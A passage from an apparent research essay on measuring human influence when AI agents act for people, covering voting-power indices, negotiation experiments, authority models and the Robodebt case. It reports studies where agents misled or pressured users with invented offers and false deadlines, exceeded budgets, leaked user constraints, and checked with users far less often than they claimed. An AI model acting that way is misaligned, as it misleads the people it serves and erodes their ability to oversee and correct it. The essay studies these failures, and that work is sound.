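Dworkin doesn't think equal influence is a good ideal. Some people have more influence because they have studied an issue or earned others' trust, and it would be odd to want them to hold back. He objects to a billionaire's political influence because it comes from an unjust distribution of wealth. Similarly, he thinks women have too little power in most societies because of discrimination, and that if the discrimination were gone, a difference in average influence between men and women wouldn't by itself be a fault.

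Dworkin's argument is a good reason to record where influence comes from as well as how unequal it is. The amount is still worth measuring, because someone who fully accepts his argument can still object when a machine leaves all citizens with no influence.

### Whether power is a fixed sum

The voting examples also bear on an old dispute about whether one person can gain power only if another loses it. Read (2012), in *Is Power Zero-Sum or Variable-Sum?*, finds the zero-sum view in ancient China and Java and in modern theories of international relations. Robert Gilpin, for instance, held that when one state gains power, another must lose it, because power is always relative.

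The sociologist Talcott Parsons made the fullest case against this view. In 1956 the sociologist C. Wright Mills had argued that a small elite was gathering more and more power in the United States. Parsons replied that Mills had looked only at how people divide power and had ignored how they create it. An encyclopedia entry on Parsons's distinction defines *distributive* power as the power of A over B and *collective* power as what A and B can do together.

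In 1963 Parsons compared power to bank credit:

1. Depositors trust a bank with their savings, and the bank lends most of the money out. Firms invest it, so the economy grows.
2. Citizens similarly commit themselves to obeying a government's laws and supporting its policies. The government can then do things that nobody could do before. Parsons's main example was the New Deal, the expansion of the US government's role in the economy in the 1930s.
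3. If too many depositors want their money back at once, the credit system collapses. Political power can shrink in the same way when citizens lose trust in their government, and nobody has to gain what it loses.
4. If a government only carries out routine business, no new power is created and one group's gain is another's loss. A fixed sum is therefore a special case.

In *The Concept of Influence*, Parsons made the same argument about influence, with people who lend their names and reputations to voluntary associations as the depositors.

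The first table supports Parsons on one point, that total influence isn't fixed. The sum of individual influence can be 1.5, 1, 0.75 or zero, depending on the rule. When a group switches from majority rule to dictatorship, the dictator gains 1/2 and the other two members lose a total of 1. But Gilpin's claim is true of shares of influence, because one party's share can rise only if another's falls. Much of the dispute disappears once each side specifies whether it means an amount or a share.

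Read identifies a more serious weakness in Parsons's theory. The theory describes growth in the power of the whole system, but not whether any individual gains from it. It also doesn't distinguish power that serves shared goals from power that a privileged group uses for itself. The delivery firm, for example, could do more after automation, while its dispatchers lost their say. Even if Parsons was right that power can grow, Mills could still have been right about the elite. Read adds that an irresponsible elite can become stronger while society as a whole becomes weaker.

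### What random voting leaves out

All of these figures except the joint influence of a whole electorate depend on the assumption that other people vote as if by tossing a fair coin. Penrose admitted that this doesn't fit the facts closely. He defended it by arguing that the future decisions of elected representatives are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it appears to the voter.

The assumption matters a lot in a large electorate. In the majority vote of 1,000,001 people, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is about 1 in 1,253 if everyone votes by flipping a fair coin. If each voter instead had a 51% chance of voting yes, the chance would be less than 1 in $10^{89}$. The group of 2,000 who voted together would also lose nearly all of its influence, because it would need to overcome a margin of about 20,000 votes.

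A third possibility is that all voters have the same unknown chance of saying yes, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover compare such voters to identical clones. Each voter's chance of being decisive is then 1 in 1,000,001, so the individual figures add up to exactly 1. This is the Shapley–Shubik index again. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that the index follows from this assumption.

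Under all three assumptions, the electorate's joint influence is still 1, because there are no outside votes to make assumptions about. But that figure doesn't account for how hard it is for a million people to agree, so it is best read as an upper limit on what they could do.

Random voting also makes every alliance equally likely. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) proposes giving more weight to groups whose members can work together easily. In a parliament, an alliance between a far-left and a far-right party would then count for less. This brings the figures closer to actual politics, but someone has to judge how cohesive each group is, and that judgment may be out of date after the next election.

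In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) defend the simpler measure because it describes the power that the rules give people before anyone knows how they will vote. This makes it good for comparing constitutions but bad for predicting elections. Coleman similarly held that such an analysis can't predict behaviour by itself but is useful for making predictions.

The assumption is harder to defend for AI systems. With two AIs on the committee of three, the remaining person's influence is 1/2 if the AIs vote independently and zero if they are copies that always vote alike. Researchers can measure how often the AIs agree by giving them the same past proposals. They would also need to check how often each AI's vote matches its owner's wishes, because an AI that always votes as its owner wants may leave the owner with as much influence as before.

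## Crediting an AI agent's actions to the person it acts for

Suppose each member of the committee of three sends an AI agent to vote in her place, and each agent votes exactly as she would have voted. The votes and results are the same whether we credit the votes to the members or to the agents, but each member has an influence of 1/2 in the first case and zero in the second, as though a machine decided everything.

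The gap between the two counts widens when agents let people do more than they could alone. A member who has time for two committees might use agents to take part in twenty. Her measured influence grows tenfold if the agents' actions are credited to her and falls to zero if they are not.

Economists call the person an agent acts for the *principal*, and an AI system that acts for a principal is an *AI delegate*. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists delegates already on sale. Some call companies to dispute a bill or cancel a subscription, and others book restaurants or make sales calls. An agent might ignore what its principal wants, so crediting the principal with everything the agent does would be too generous. But the principal should get credit for some of it, just as a dictated letter is credited to the person who dictated it and not to the typist.

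### Whether delegation is a loss

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI does not necessarily mean losing control. He thinks delegating to aligned AI, which reliably pursues what people want, could increase our "effective control", and that refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. He describes people as often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

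Crediting an agent's actions to the person it acts for is plausible in much ordinary delegation. Someone who can't follow a contract has little control over what she is agreeing to, and a good lawyer gives her more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a similar case in business, where AI agents bargain with suppliers that a firm couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one. Nobody would have bargained with those suppliers without the agents, so the firm has gained influence without any employee giving it up.

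Kulveit and colleagues are more worried, because they expect AI systems to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to oversee. They imagine politicians who officially make the decisions but rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass, for drafting them, and even for knowing what the law is. A principal who can't follow or reverse what her agents do might be one in name only, like a monarch whose ministers govern on her behalf.

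Davidson is happy with the politicians' situation as long as the AI is well aligned. He cares whether decisions are good for humans, or are what humans would have wanted, but these are different standards. A wise and kind AI could make good decisions for people who had no influence over it, which Barry would call luck. Doing what humans would have wanted is closer to influence, provided the decisions would have been different if humans had wanted something else.

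So the two sides disagree less about delegation than about how often this condition will hold and whether anyone could tell if it stopped holding. Researchers can check whether it holds for a particular agent and principal.

### A test for a delegate's actions

Four questions help to decide how far an agent's action counts as its principal's:

1. *Responsiveness:* would the outcome change if the principal wanted something else?
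2. *Reserve control:* can she understand what the agent is doing, override it and replace it?
3. *Origin:* did she form her wishes herself, or did the agent form them for her?
4. *Substitution:* would another principal have got the same result?

Responsiveness is Barry's decisiveness applied to a person who acts through an agent. To measure it, researchers give the agent a different wish and run the task again. Suppose a tenant's agent gets her a lease that allows pets in 80% of runs when she wants one, and in 70% of runs when she has told it she doesn't care. Her wish raised the chance of getting that lease by ten percentage points. Most of the other 70 points are luck, because most of the landlords would have allowed pets anyway.

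Real landlords don't behave identically twice, which makes it hard to compare negotiations in which an agent discloses different things. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by having the other party follow fixed rules. Researchers can then change one thing the agent discloses and work out how much worse the disclosure made the outcome for the principal.

Disclosures matter because influence can also shift to the other side. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. In financial-advice scenarios, the model changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, so the user lost influence to whoever supplied the false information.

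Reserve control covers the many cases in which the principal does nothing. Philip Pettit argues that people can control a process without steering it, as long as they would step in if it went off course. He calls this *virtual control* and uses it to explain how self-interest can govern behaviour that is mostly habit. For example, a shopper may go to the same supermarket for years without comparing prices, but she would start comparing them if her bill doubled.

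Pettit later added a related idea, *counter-control*. Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* discusses it as a way to explain how someone can interfere with you without dominating you. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When he asks for a drink that evening, she refuses. She is restricting his choice, but on terms that he set and can end.

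An AI delegate could refuse its principal in the same way without taking anything from her. But the arrangement with the key works because the man knows where the key is, trusts his friend to return it and can wait a day. The research institute Data & Society lists equivalent conditions for AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026): users need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it does, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to step in before a small error becomes a serious one. The last condition matters because a right to cancel is of little use if the agent has already wired the money.

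Many principals will rely on the agent to tell them when something needs their attention, and current agents are bad at this. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of situations that usually differ in only one feature, such as whether the action can be undone. Models often recommended checking with the user when they only had to judge a proposed action, but every model checked less often when it carried out the task itself. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A user who asked that model about its policy would greatly overestimate how many decisions would reach her.

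Being able to replace an agent gives a person real but imprecise control over what it does. Similarly, the post *democracy setup and control* (2007), on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, says that setting up an elected assembly gives people some control over how decisions get made, but not over a particular decision the assembly reaches. A tenant who hires a tougher agent likewise influences her deals in general but may have no say over a particular clause. If all the agents on the market run on one model, switching agents won't change much.

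An agent can also make itself look responsive by changing what its principal wants. Suppose it talks a tenant out of wanting a garden and then finds her a flat without one. The agent is responsive, because it would have found her a garden if she had still wanted one, and she has no complaint, because she got what she wanted. To find out where her wishes came from, researchers could record them before she first uses the agent, then compare how they change with how the wishes of similar people change when they use a different agent or none.

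A change of mind isn't a failure by itself, since the agent may simply have told her that flats with gardens cost twice as much. A reasonable check is whether she would still accept the change after hearing the case for it from someone with nothing to gain.

Substitution means keeping the same agent and changing the person it acts for. If a hundred tenants with very different wishes all end up with the same lease, the lease reflects the agent or the housing market. If a hundred tenants with the same wishes get different leases, something else about them affects the result, such as how well they give instructions. It is not a concern if people with the same wishes get the same result, since each of them might have got something else by asking for it.

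### Dividing up the credit

The results of such swaps can be turned into rough shares:

1. Choose a group of principals, a set of models and one standard task.
2. Have every principal use every model.
3. Run each pairing many times against the same opponent.
4. Calculate how much of the variation in outcomes goes with the principal, how much with the model, and how much remains between identical runs.

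In an invented case, Mina and Omar each use two models to negotiate a discount on a year's rent. These are their average discounts:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mina | $430 | $296 |
| Omar | $304 | $170 |

The overall average is $300. Mina is about $63 above it and Omar about $63 below it, whichever model they use. Model X is about $67 above the average and Model Y about $67 below it, whoever uses them. Identical runs typically differ from their own average by about $39. Statisticians square these distances to get variances, which they can add up:

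$$\underbrace{63^2}_{\text{principal}} + \underbrace{67^2}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{39^2}_{\text{chance}} \approx 4{,}000 + 4{,}500 + 1{,}500 = 10{,}000$$

The principal therefore accounts for 40% of the variation, the model for 45% and chance for 15%. The variation in real data would usually have a fourth part, because some principals get more out of one model than another.

Step 3 is easy to skimp on. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs and found that a model's score on a single run of a test could vary by 2.2 to 6 percentage points. Identical runs differed even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. If researchers ran each pairing only once, they would credit some of this random variation to Mina or to the model.

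The shares also depend on what the researchers let vary. If Mina and Omar had both used Model X, the model couldn't have accounted for any of the difference between them. The principal's share would have been 40/55, or 73%, although neither had become any more influential. If they had sent identical instructions through both models, the model's share would have been 45/60, or 75%. Readers therefore need to know what each study let vary before they compare shares from two studies.

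The shares describe only differences between outcomes. If Mina and Omar would have got no discount without an agent, the $300 average discount is the most important effect of delegation, but the split doesn't include it.

### Experiments in which agents bargain for people

The best evidence that a principal can keep influence after delegating comes from Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*. The economists had participants write instructions for two AI agents, one to buy a used Toyota and one to sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents got better deals, so they all had the same goal, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by a company that sells simulated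 customers, reports 299 participants and another 304 who bargained in person for comparison.

Agents running on the same model with the same goal reached different deals. According to notes that Bronevetsky (2026) published in *Agentic Interactions* on a talk by Imas, 73% of the variation in outcomes was associated with the individual people the agents acted for. The wording of the instructions explained 63% of the variation, and measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%. These figures overlap because people's traits affect what they write. According to eLLMo, people who bargained in person most often split the money evenly, doing so in about 35% of deals, compared with 14% for the agents.

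The 73% shows that who wrote the instructions mattered a great deal, but it is a share of the variation with only one model, like the 73% that Mina and Omar would have had with Model X alone. The researchers also tried better models and found little difference, possibly because buyers' and sellers' agents improved together and the gains cancelled out.

The 73% also isn't all control. Women and men got different results even though the agents didn't know who had written their instructions, and the gap was the reverse of the one between people bargaining in person. Something in how people wrote must have affected the price. If a seller's habit of writing politely costs her $500, the outcome depends on her, but not in a way she chose. People can turn that kind of influence into control only if they have what Imas and colleagues call *machine fluency*, the ability to get an agent to pursue one's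 goal.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, reversed this design by giving all the agents standard instructions and varying the model. Nine models negotiated over real products, including phones, cars and houses. The choice of buyer model changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while the choice of seller model changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Compared with deals where both sides used the same strong model, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less.

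These models are old, and newer ones may well have smaller gaps, but the mistakes are more instructive than the gaps. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Other agents stayed within the budget but bargained less hard when it was generous, and the average discount was almost nine points higher for the tightest budgets than for the loosest. All the buyers wanted the lowest possible price, but their agents treated permission to spend money as a wish to spend it, so the outcome changed with the budget even though the buyers' wishes were the same.

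Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also used real goods, and both the people and the models varied. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with a budget of $100 per person then traded for them on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene. The company ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, a random half of the agents used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

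Employees represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

The employees with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for those with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred the deal Haiku got them. This is a serious problem for reserve control, because people can't step in to correct a disadvantage they don't know about.

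Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, which seems to contradict Imas and colleagues. But the people selling the Toyota wrote a whole strategy and practised it, while Anthropic's employees only had a short interview that Claude turned into instructions. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in the interview. The agents therefore responded much more to what people wanted to be paid than to how people wanted them to haggle.

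The person an agent acts for may have more influence by staying involved than by only giving instructions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had a written description of their user with agents that could consult the user during a negotiation. Across 11,200 runs with eight models and seven bargaining games, being able to consult the user raised that side's payout by an average of 13.7%. The increase was 7% when the user took part only in the first consultation, and there was none when the user always answered with some version of "I'll leave it to you."

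Another AI model simulated the users, so part of the gain may come from having two capable models working for the same side. The gain was largest in simple haggling over a price, and close to zero in games where both sides could profit by finding a good exchange.

When a user was present, agents misled or pressured that user in 14.3% of games. For example, they reported offers that the other side hadn't made or left out an important alternative. One agent said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Agents misled or pressured passive users as well, and this behavior was unrelated to how good the deal was. Users couldn't see the negotiation and relied on the agent's account of it, so their approval of the final deal is weak evidence that they controlled it.

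People seem to like staying involved even when delegating would earn them more money. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI adviser over an AI delegate that acted for them, yet groups gained most when delegates were available. Someone who turns down the extra money may be choosing well, since she may value deciding for herself.

### Who gets the model's share

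Mina deserves some credit for the model's 45% if she picked Model X because it bargains well, as she would for choosing a good lawyer, but not if her landlord's website assigned it to her. Anthropic assigned models to employees at random in its mixed runs, so the employees deserve no credit for the difference in results between Opus and Haiku.

An agent's actions could instead be credited to its developer. A company that deliberately trains its model to hold out for a better price has influence over every deal the model makes, and control over them too if the training has the intended effect. This influence looks modest in a single deal, because the principal's instructions and chance also affect the outcome. But unlike their effects, the developer's influence doesn't cancel out across many deals.

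Suppose 100 randomly chosen tenants all use the same model, which could be either X or Y depending on what the developer releases. The variance in their *average* discount is

$$\underbrace{4{,}500}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\frac{4{,}000 + 1{,}500}{100}}_{\text{principals and chance}} = 4{,}555$$

so the model accounts for 99% of it, up from 45% for one tenant. With ten million tenants, the principals' part all but disappears. An update that made the agent settle for $50 less would then move $500 million a year from tenants to landlords, while each tenant might reasonably put her own result down to a bad day. Measuring one person at a time would badly understate the developer's influence over the rental market.

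Sometimes the model's share belongs to nobody. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) provides a likely example from a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents for customers dealt with AI agents for restaurants and builders. The best models came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of search results. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% for GPT-4o and by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

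One reason may be that all the models tended strongly to accept the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. The customers didn't want this, and it is hard to see why any developer would have. Switching to a different developer's model wouldn't have helped a customer, because every model did it. Fast businesses gained sales, but they didn't control the agents either. A developer that discovered the tendency and could train it away would gain some influence over it, so the answer may change once someone publishes the finding.

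The habit also wouldn't show up in a split like Mina and Omar's, because a bias that all models share adds nothing to the variation between models. The model's share could be zero even if the models were distorting every deal. To detect the bias, researchers have to compare the agents with something else, such as human shoppers or the best available choice. Bansal and colleagues could measure how much customers were losing because they had calculated the ideal result.

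### Unequal delegates

Whether delegation gives one person more influence also depends on other people's agents. If two people want the same flat and both get better agents, neither has a better chance of getting it. If only one gets a better agent, the other loses influence despite doing nothing differently. People don't compete with each other when they fill in tax forms, so everyone can gain from having an agent do it.

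Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that people can be unequal in whether they have a usable AI agent, how good it is, and how many they have. They argue that this goes beyond earlier gaps in access to technology because agents pursue goals on their users' behalf and compete directly with one another. Someone with a thousand agents is more like an employer with a large workforce than the owner of a better tool. People with fewer alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents, so a bad agent or an interruption in service will hurt them most.

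None of this has to make society less equal. Wealthy people have long had lawyers, accountants and assistants, and Sharp and colleagues think widely available agents could give others some of the same help, for instance by claiming benefits those people are entitled to. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could greatly reduce the power that online platforms have over their users, but warns that well-resourced people might come to dominate others through their agents. The bargaining experiments can't show which effect will be larger, because that depends on prices and on who controls the agents.

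Evaluators should therefore test each delegate against the opponents its principal will actually face. A tenant's agent that does well against other tenants' agents may do badly against the agent her landlord can afford.

### Influence and legal liability

Courts have to decide who pays when an agent causes harm, but the person who pays is often not the person whose influence the agent carries. In many places, the owner of a dog is liable for a bite even if he did everything he could to prevent it. There may be good reasons for this rule, since it compensates the victim and encourages owners to be careful, but it doesn't mean that the owner wanted the bite or could have stopped it.

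AI agents will produce many cases like this because they sometimes act beyond their instructions, as Anthropic reported of its own models in October 2026. *Acting with AI* observes that harm can occur in ways the user didn't fully choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee. It proposes treating cases differently depending on whether the person used the AI as a mere tool, planned the action with it, or had an agent that strayed from its instructions on its own. This tracks influence more closely than always blaming the user would, but its purpose is still to decide who is liable for harm.

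Data & Society warns that users of AI agents could become "liability sponges", blamed for failures they lack the authority or resources to prevent. If one of the delivery firm's vans causes an accident on an unsafe route, the dispatcher who approved the plan might be legally responsible, even though he had no time to read it. Counting him as the person who decided the route would credit him with influence he didn't have.

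## Measuring human control inside an automated institution

The dispatcher who approves routes he has no time to read still has the right to reject them, but the vans would go the same way if he were on holiday. Meanwhile, the firm delivers to more cities than ever. Describing both facts takes two quantities. *External reach* is how much an institution can change in the world outside it. *Internal human control* is the part of its decisions that people inside it actually determine. Multiplying them gives a first estimate of the influence people exercise through the institution:

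$$\text{human influence} \approx \text{external reach} \times \text{internal human control}$$

A hypothetical firm has a reach of 100, and its people determine 60% of what it does, so their influence is 60. Automation then triples the firm's reach to 300 but cuts the share its people determine to 10%, so their influence halves to 30.

The estimate can go badly wrong if every decision counts equally. Suppose a hospital makes 100 decisions. Its managers decide whether to close a ward, and software makes the other 99, all about ordering supplies. By number of decisions, the human part is 1%. But if the ward closure accounts for 80 of the hospital's 100 units of reach, the managers have an influence of 80. It is safer to sort decisions by kind, calculate the product for each kind and add up the results.

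### Formal and real authority

Human control inside an institution is hard to determine from its organisation chart, because the person with the right to decide may not be the one who does. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard economic model of this gap. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a company's board, but top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions below them propose.

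The model has a boss and a subordinate, who can carry out one project or none:

1. Several possible projects look alike at first, and at least one of them would be very bad.
2. The boss finds out what each project would bring with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$.
3. If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposes.
4. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves his proposal, because choosing for herself might land her with the very bad project.
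5. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

The subordinate therefore in effect makes the decision with probability $(1-E)e$. The next table uses invented numbers to show a case where the subordinate is an AI system that improves while its boss falls behind.

| | $E$ | $e$ | Boss decides | AI in effect decides | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
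| Later version | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The boss can overrule the AI at any time in both rows, so her formal authority hasn't changed. But her real authority has dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, the same fall as in the firm whose human influence halved. If the early subordinate had been a person, people would have decided 80% of the time. Replacing him with an equally capable AI system would have cut the human share of decisions to 60% without the boss noticing a difference.

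Overload is one reason $E$ can fall. In management, the span of control is the limit on how many subordinates one manager can direct. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. A manager who spends 40 hours a week supervising ten people has four hours for each. With 400 agents, she has six minutes for each.

A boss with plenty of time may also stop checking, because a good subordinate makes it less worthwhile. In the model, the boss's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ measures how closely their aims match. If the subordinate is informed with probability $e$, an uninformed boss can still expect $\alpha e B$, so she gains only $(1-\alpha e)B$ by becoming informed. With $\alpha = 0.8$, this gain falls from $0.6B$ to $0.24B$ as $e$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Real authority can therefore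 move to an AI subordinate even if nobody is lazy or deceived.

A boss who studies every proposal she receives may still have less control than $E$ suggests. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options managers see and how it presents the trade-offs, even though managers still sign off. Aghion and Tirole assume that an informed boss knows about every project, but a manager may have read only the three on her screen. Testing whether she understands those three would then overstate her control.

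### When the AI's aims match the boss's

Not counting the time she spends, the boss can expect $(E + (1-E)e\alpha)B$ from each decision. If $\alpha = 1$, so that the AI always proposes what she would have picked, this rises from $0.8B$ with the early version to $0.955B$ with the later one, because fewer opportunities go to waste. If $\alpha = 0.5$, it falls from $0.7B$ to about $0.53B$. The two versions give the same result when $\alpha$ is about 0.76.

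That describes how well the AI serves the boss, but it could serve her well by luck, in Barry's sense. As with a single delegate, the AI's decisions count as hers only to the extent that they would change if her wishes did.

The estimate depends heavily on $r$, the share of AI-decided cases in which the outcome would follow a change in the boss's wishes. Human influence is $100(0.6 + 0.2r)$ before the change and $300(0.1 + 0.855r)$ after it. With $r = 0$, it halves from 60 to 30. But it stays the same if $r$ is only about 0.13, and with $r = 0.5$ it rises from 70 to about 158. Anyone who reports that automation has halved human influence in a firm is therefore assuming that the AI is almost completely unresponsive, and that assumption needs testing. Even a high $r$ would show only that the boss had kept her influence, since her staff could still have lost all of theirs.

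### Who loses influence inside

Leaders lose real authority to the AI, but they can gain some that their staff used to hold. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a human subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects if his boss keeps overruling him, so she has a reason to let him have his way. She doesn't have that reason with an AI system, because overruling it doesn't reduce its effort.

Middle managers are in a weaker position, since much of their real authority comes from knowing things their superiors don't. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the boss's does better to withhold information that would help the boss overrule him. He loses that option once an AI system reports on his team's work directly to the top. The leaders may then know more about their managers than before, but less about the AI.

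Front-line staff lose *discretion*, the freedom to decide how a rule applies to the person in front of them. The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in 1980 that officials such as welfare workers and police officers make public policy through these decisions, whatever the legislature intended. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Zouridis traced what happened to this discretion in the Dutch student grant system.

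Officials there once knew many of the students who applied for grants, and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned students down after seeing them arrive by car. Computers arrived in the 1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each grant but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

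Bovens and Zouridis call the last stage a *system-level bureaucracy*. They found that discretion had passed to the software designers, lawyers and policy staff who turned the law into code. Those people had to decide what vague terms meant, and an administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents move the gap between formal authority and actual control to the people who design and configure the agents. An audit that interviewed only managers and case workers would miss these people.

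Automation had some advantages over the old system. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software fully supported them, and software can't base a decision on noticing that someone came by car. But it also can't make an exception that nobody programmed. Under the old Dutch traffic rules, a prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing, but the automated system didn't allow this.

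By 2014, a computer decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year, according to *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). Such figures may understate human control, because some officials keep their discretion by adjusting their inputs until the system gives the answer they want. The paper also reports research suggesting that automation hides front-line discretion more than it moves it elsewhere.

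Staff who lose discretion may also lose the power to refuse. The economist Herbert Simon wrote that workers accept a boss's authority only within an "area of acceptance", and Aghion and Tirole list covering up a scandal and polluting a river among the orders that employees should be able to refuse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that junior workers often don't voice concerns to someone far above them, and that AI agents might do the same. If 200 officials must each sign an equal share of unlawful fines and 50 of them refuse, a quarter of the fines don't go out. If one engineer can send them all, the officials' objections make no difference. A useful measure is therefore the smallest number of people who could stop an order by refusing to carry it out.

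### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was an attempt to recover welfare overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible. It began with pilots in 2015 and lasted about four years. A Royal Commission reported on it in July 2023, and the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits told it about their income with what their employers told the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches, and an officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which officers would have taken 43 years to check at the old rate.

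To go faster, the department made people explain the difference themselves, online. If they didn't, or if they confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned $500 every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and the system could then demand money back.

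The department aimed to reduce human involvement on its side, and preferably remove it. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have predicted that most cases would end in averaging. In September 2016 the scheme grew from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the old system had handled in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging. The system could also add a 10% penalty, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

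Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A paper sent to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal sent to Cabinet soon afterwards said no new legislation would be needed, and didn't mention averaging.

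Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about the scheme's legality but left the question out of his 2017 report after officials gave him misleading explanations. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful, but nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts on this basis only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a court case. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion of debts.

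Front-line staff had objected too. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing, and other public servants who felt silenced and in some cases left. In submissions reported in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023), staff said that both they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. Under the old system, officers who thought a debt was wrong could have looked for better evidence before raising it, but Robodebt sent the letters regardless of what they thought.

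The department's reach grew about fiftyfold while its front-line staff lost most of their say. But the government did not lose power to the automation. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of it as a set of rigid rules with no freedom to depart from them. Ministers and senior officials chose the rules, heard the warnings and could have stopped at any time. They had a great deal of influence but less control, since the savings they wanted never reached the promised level. An estimate of the human part therefore depends on the decision, ranging from close to zero for many individual debts to close to one for the scheme itself.

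The Commission called Robodebt's removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But keeping people involved wouldn't have been enough, because experienced public servants were among those who misled the Ombudsman and hid legal advice.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting front-line staff on new programmes, having senior executives spend time in front-line jobs, and publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. These changes would raise Aghion and Tirole's $E$, because leaders and outsiders would know more about what the system does. Services Australia, the department's successor, says the government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. None of them gives an individual officer the right to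 block a debt that she thinks is wrong.

### How often reviewers overrule the machine

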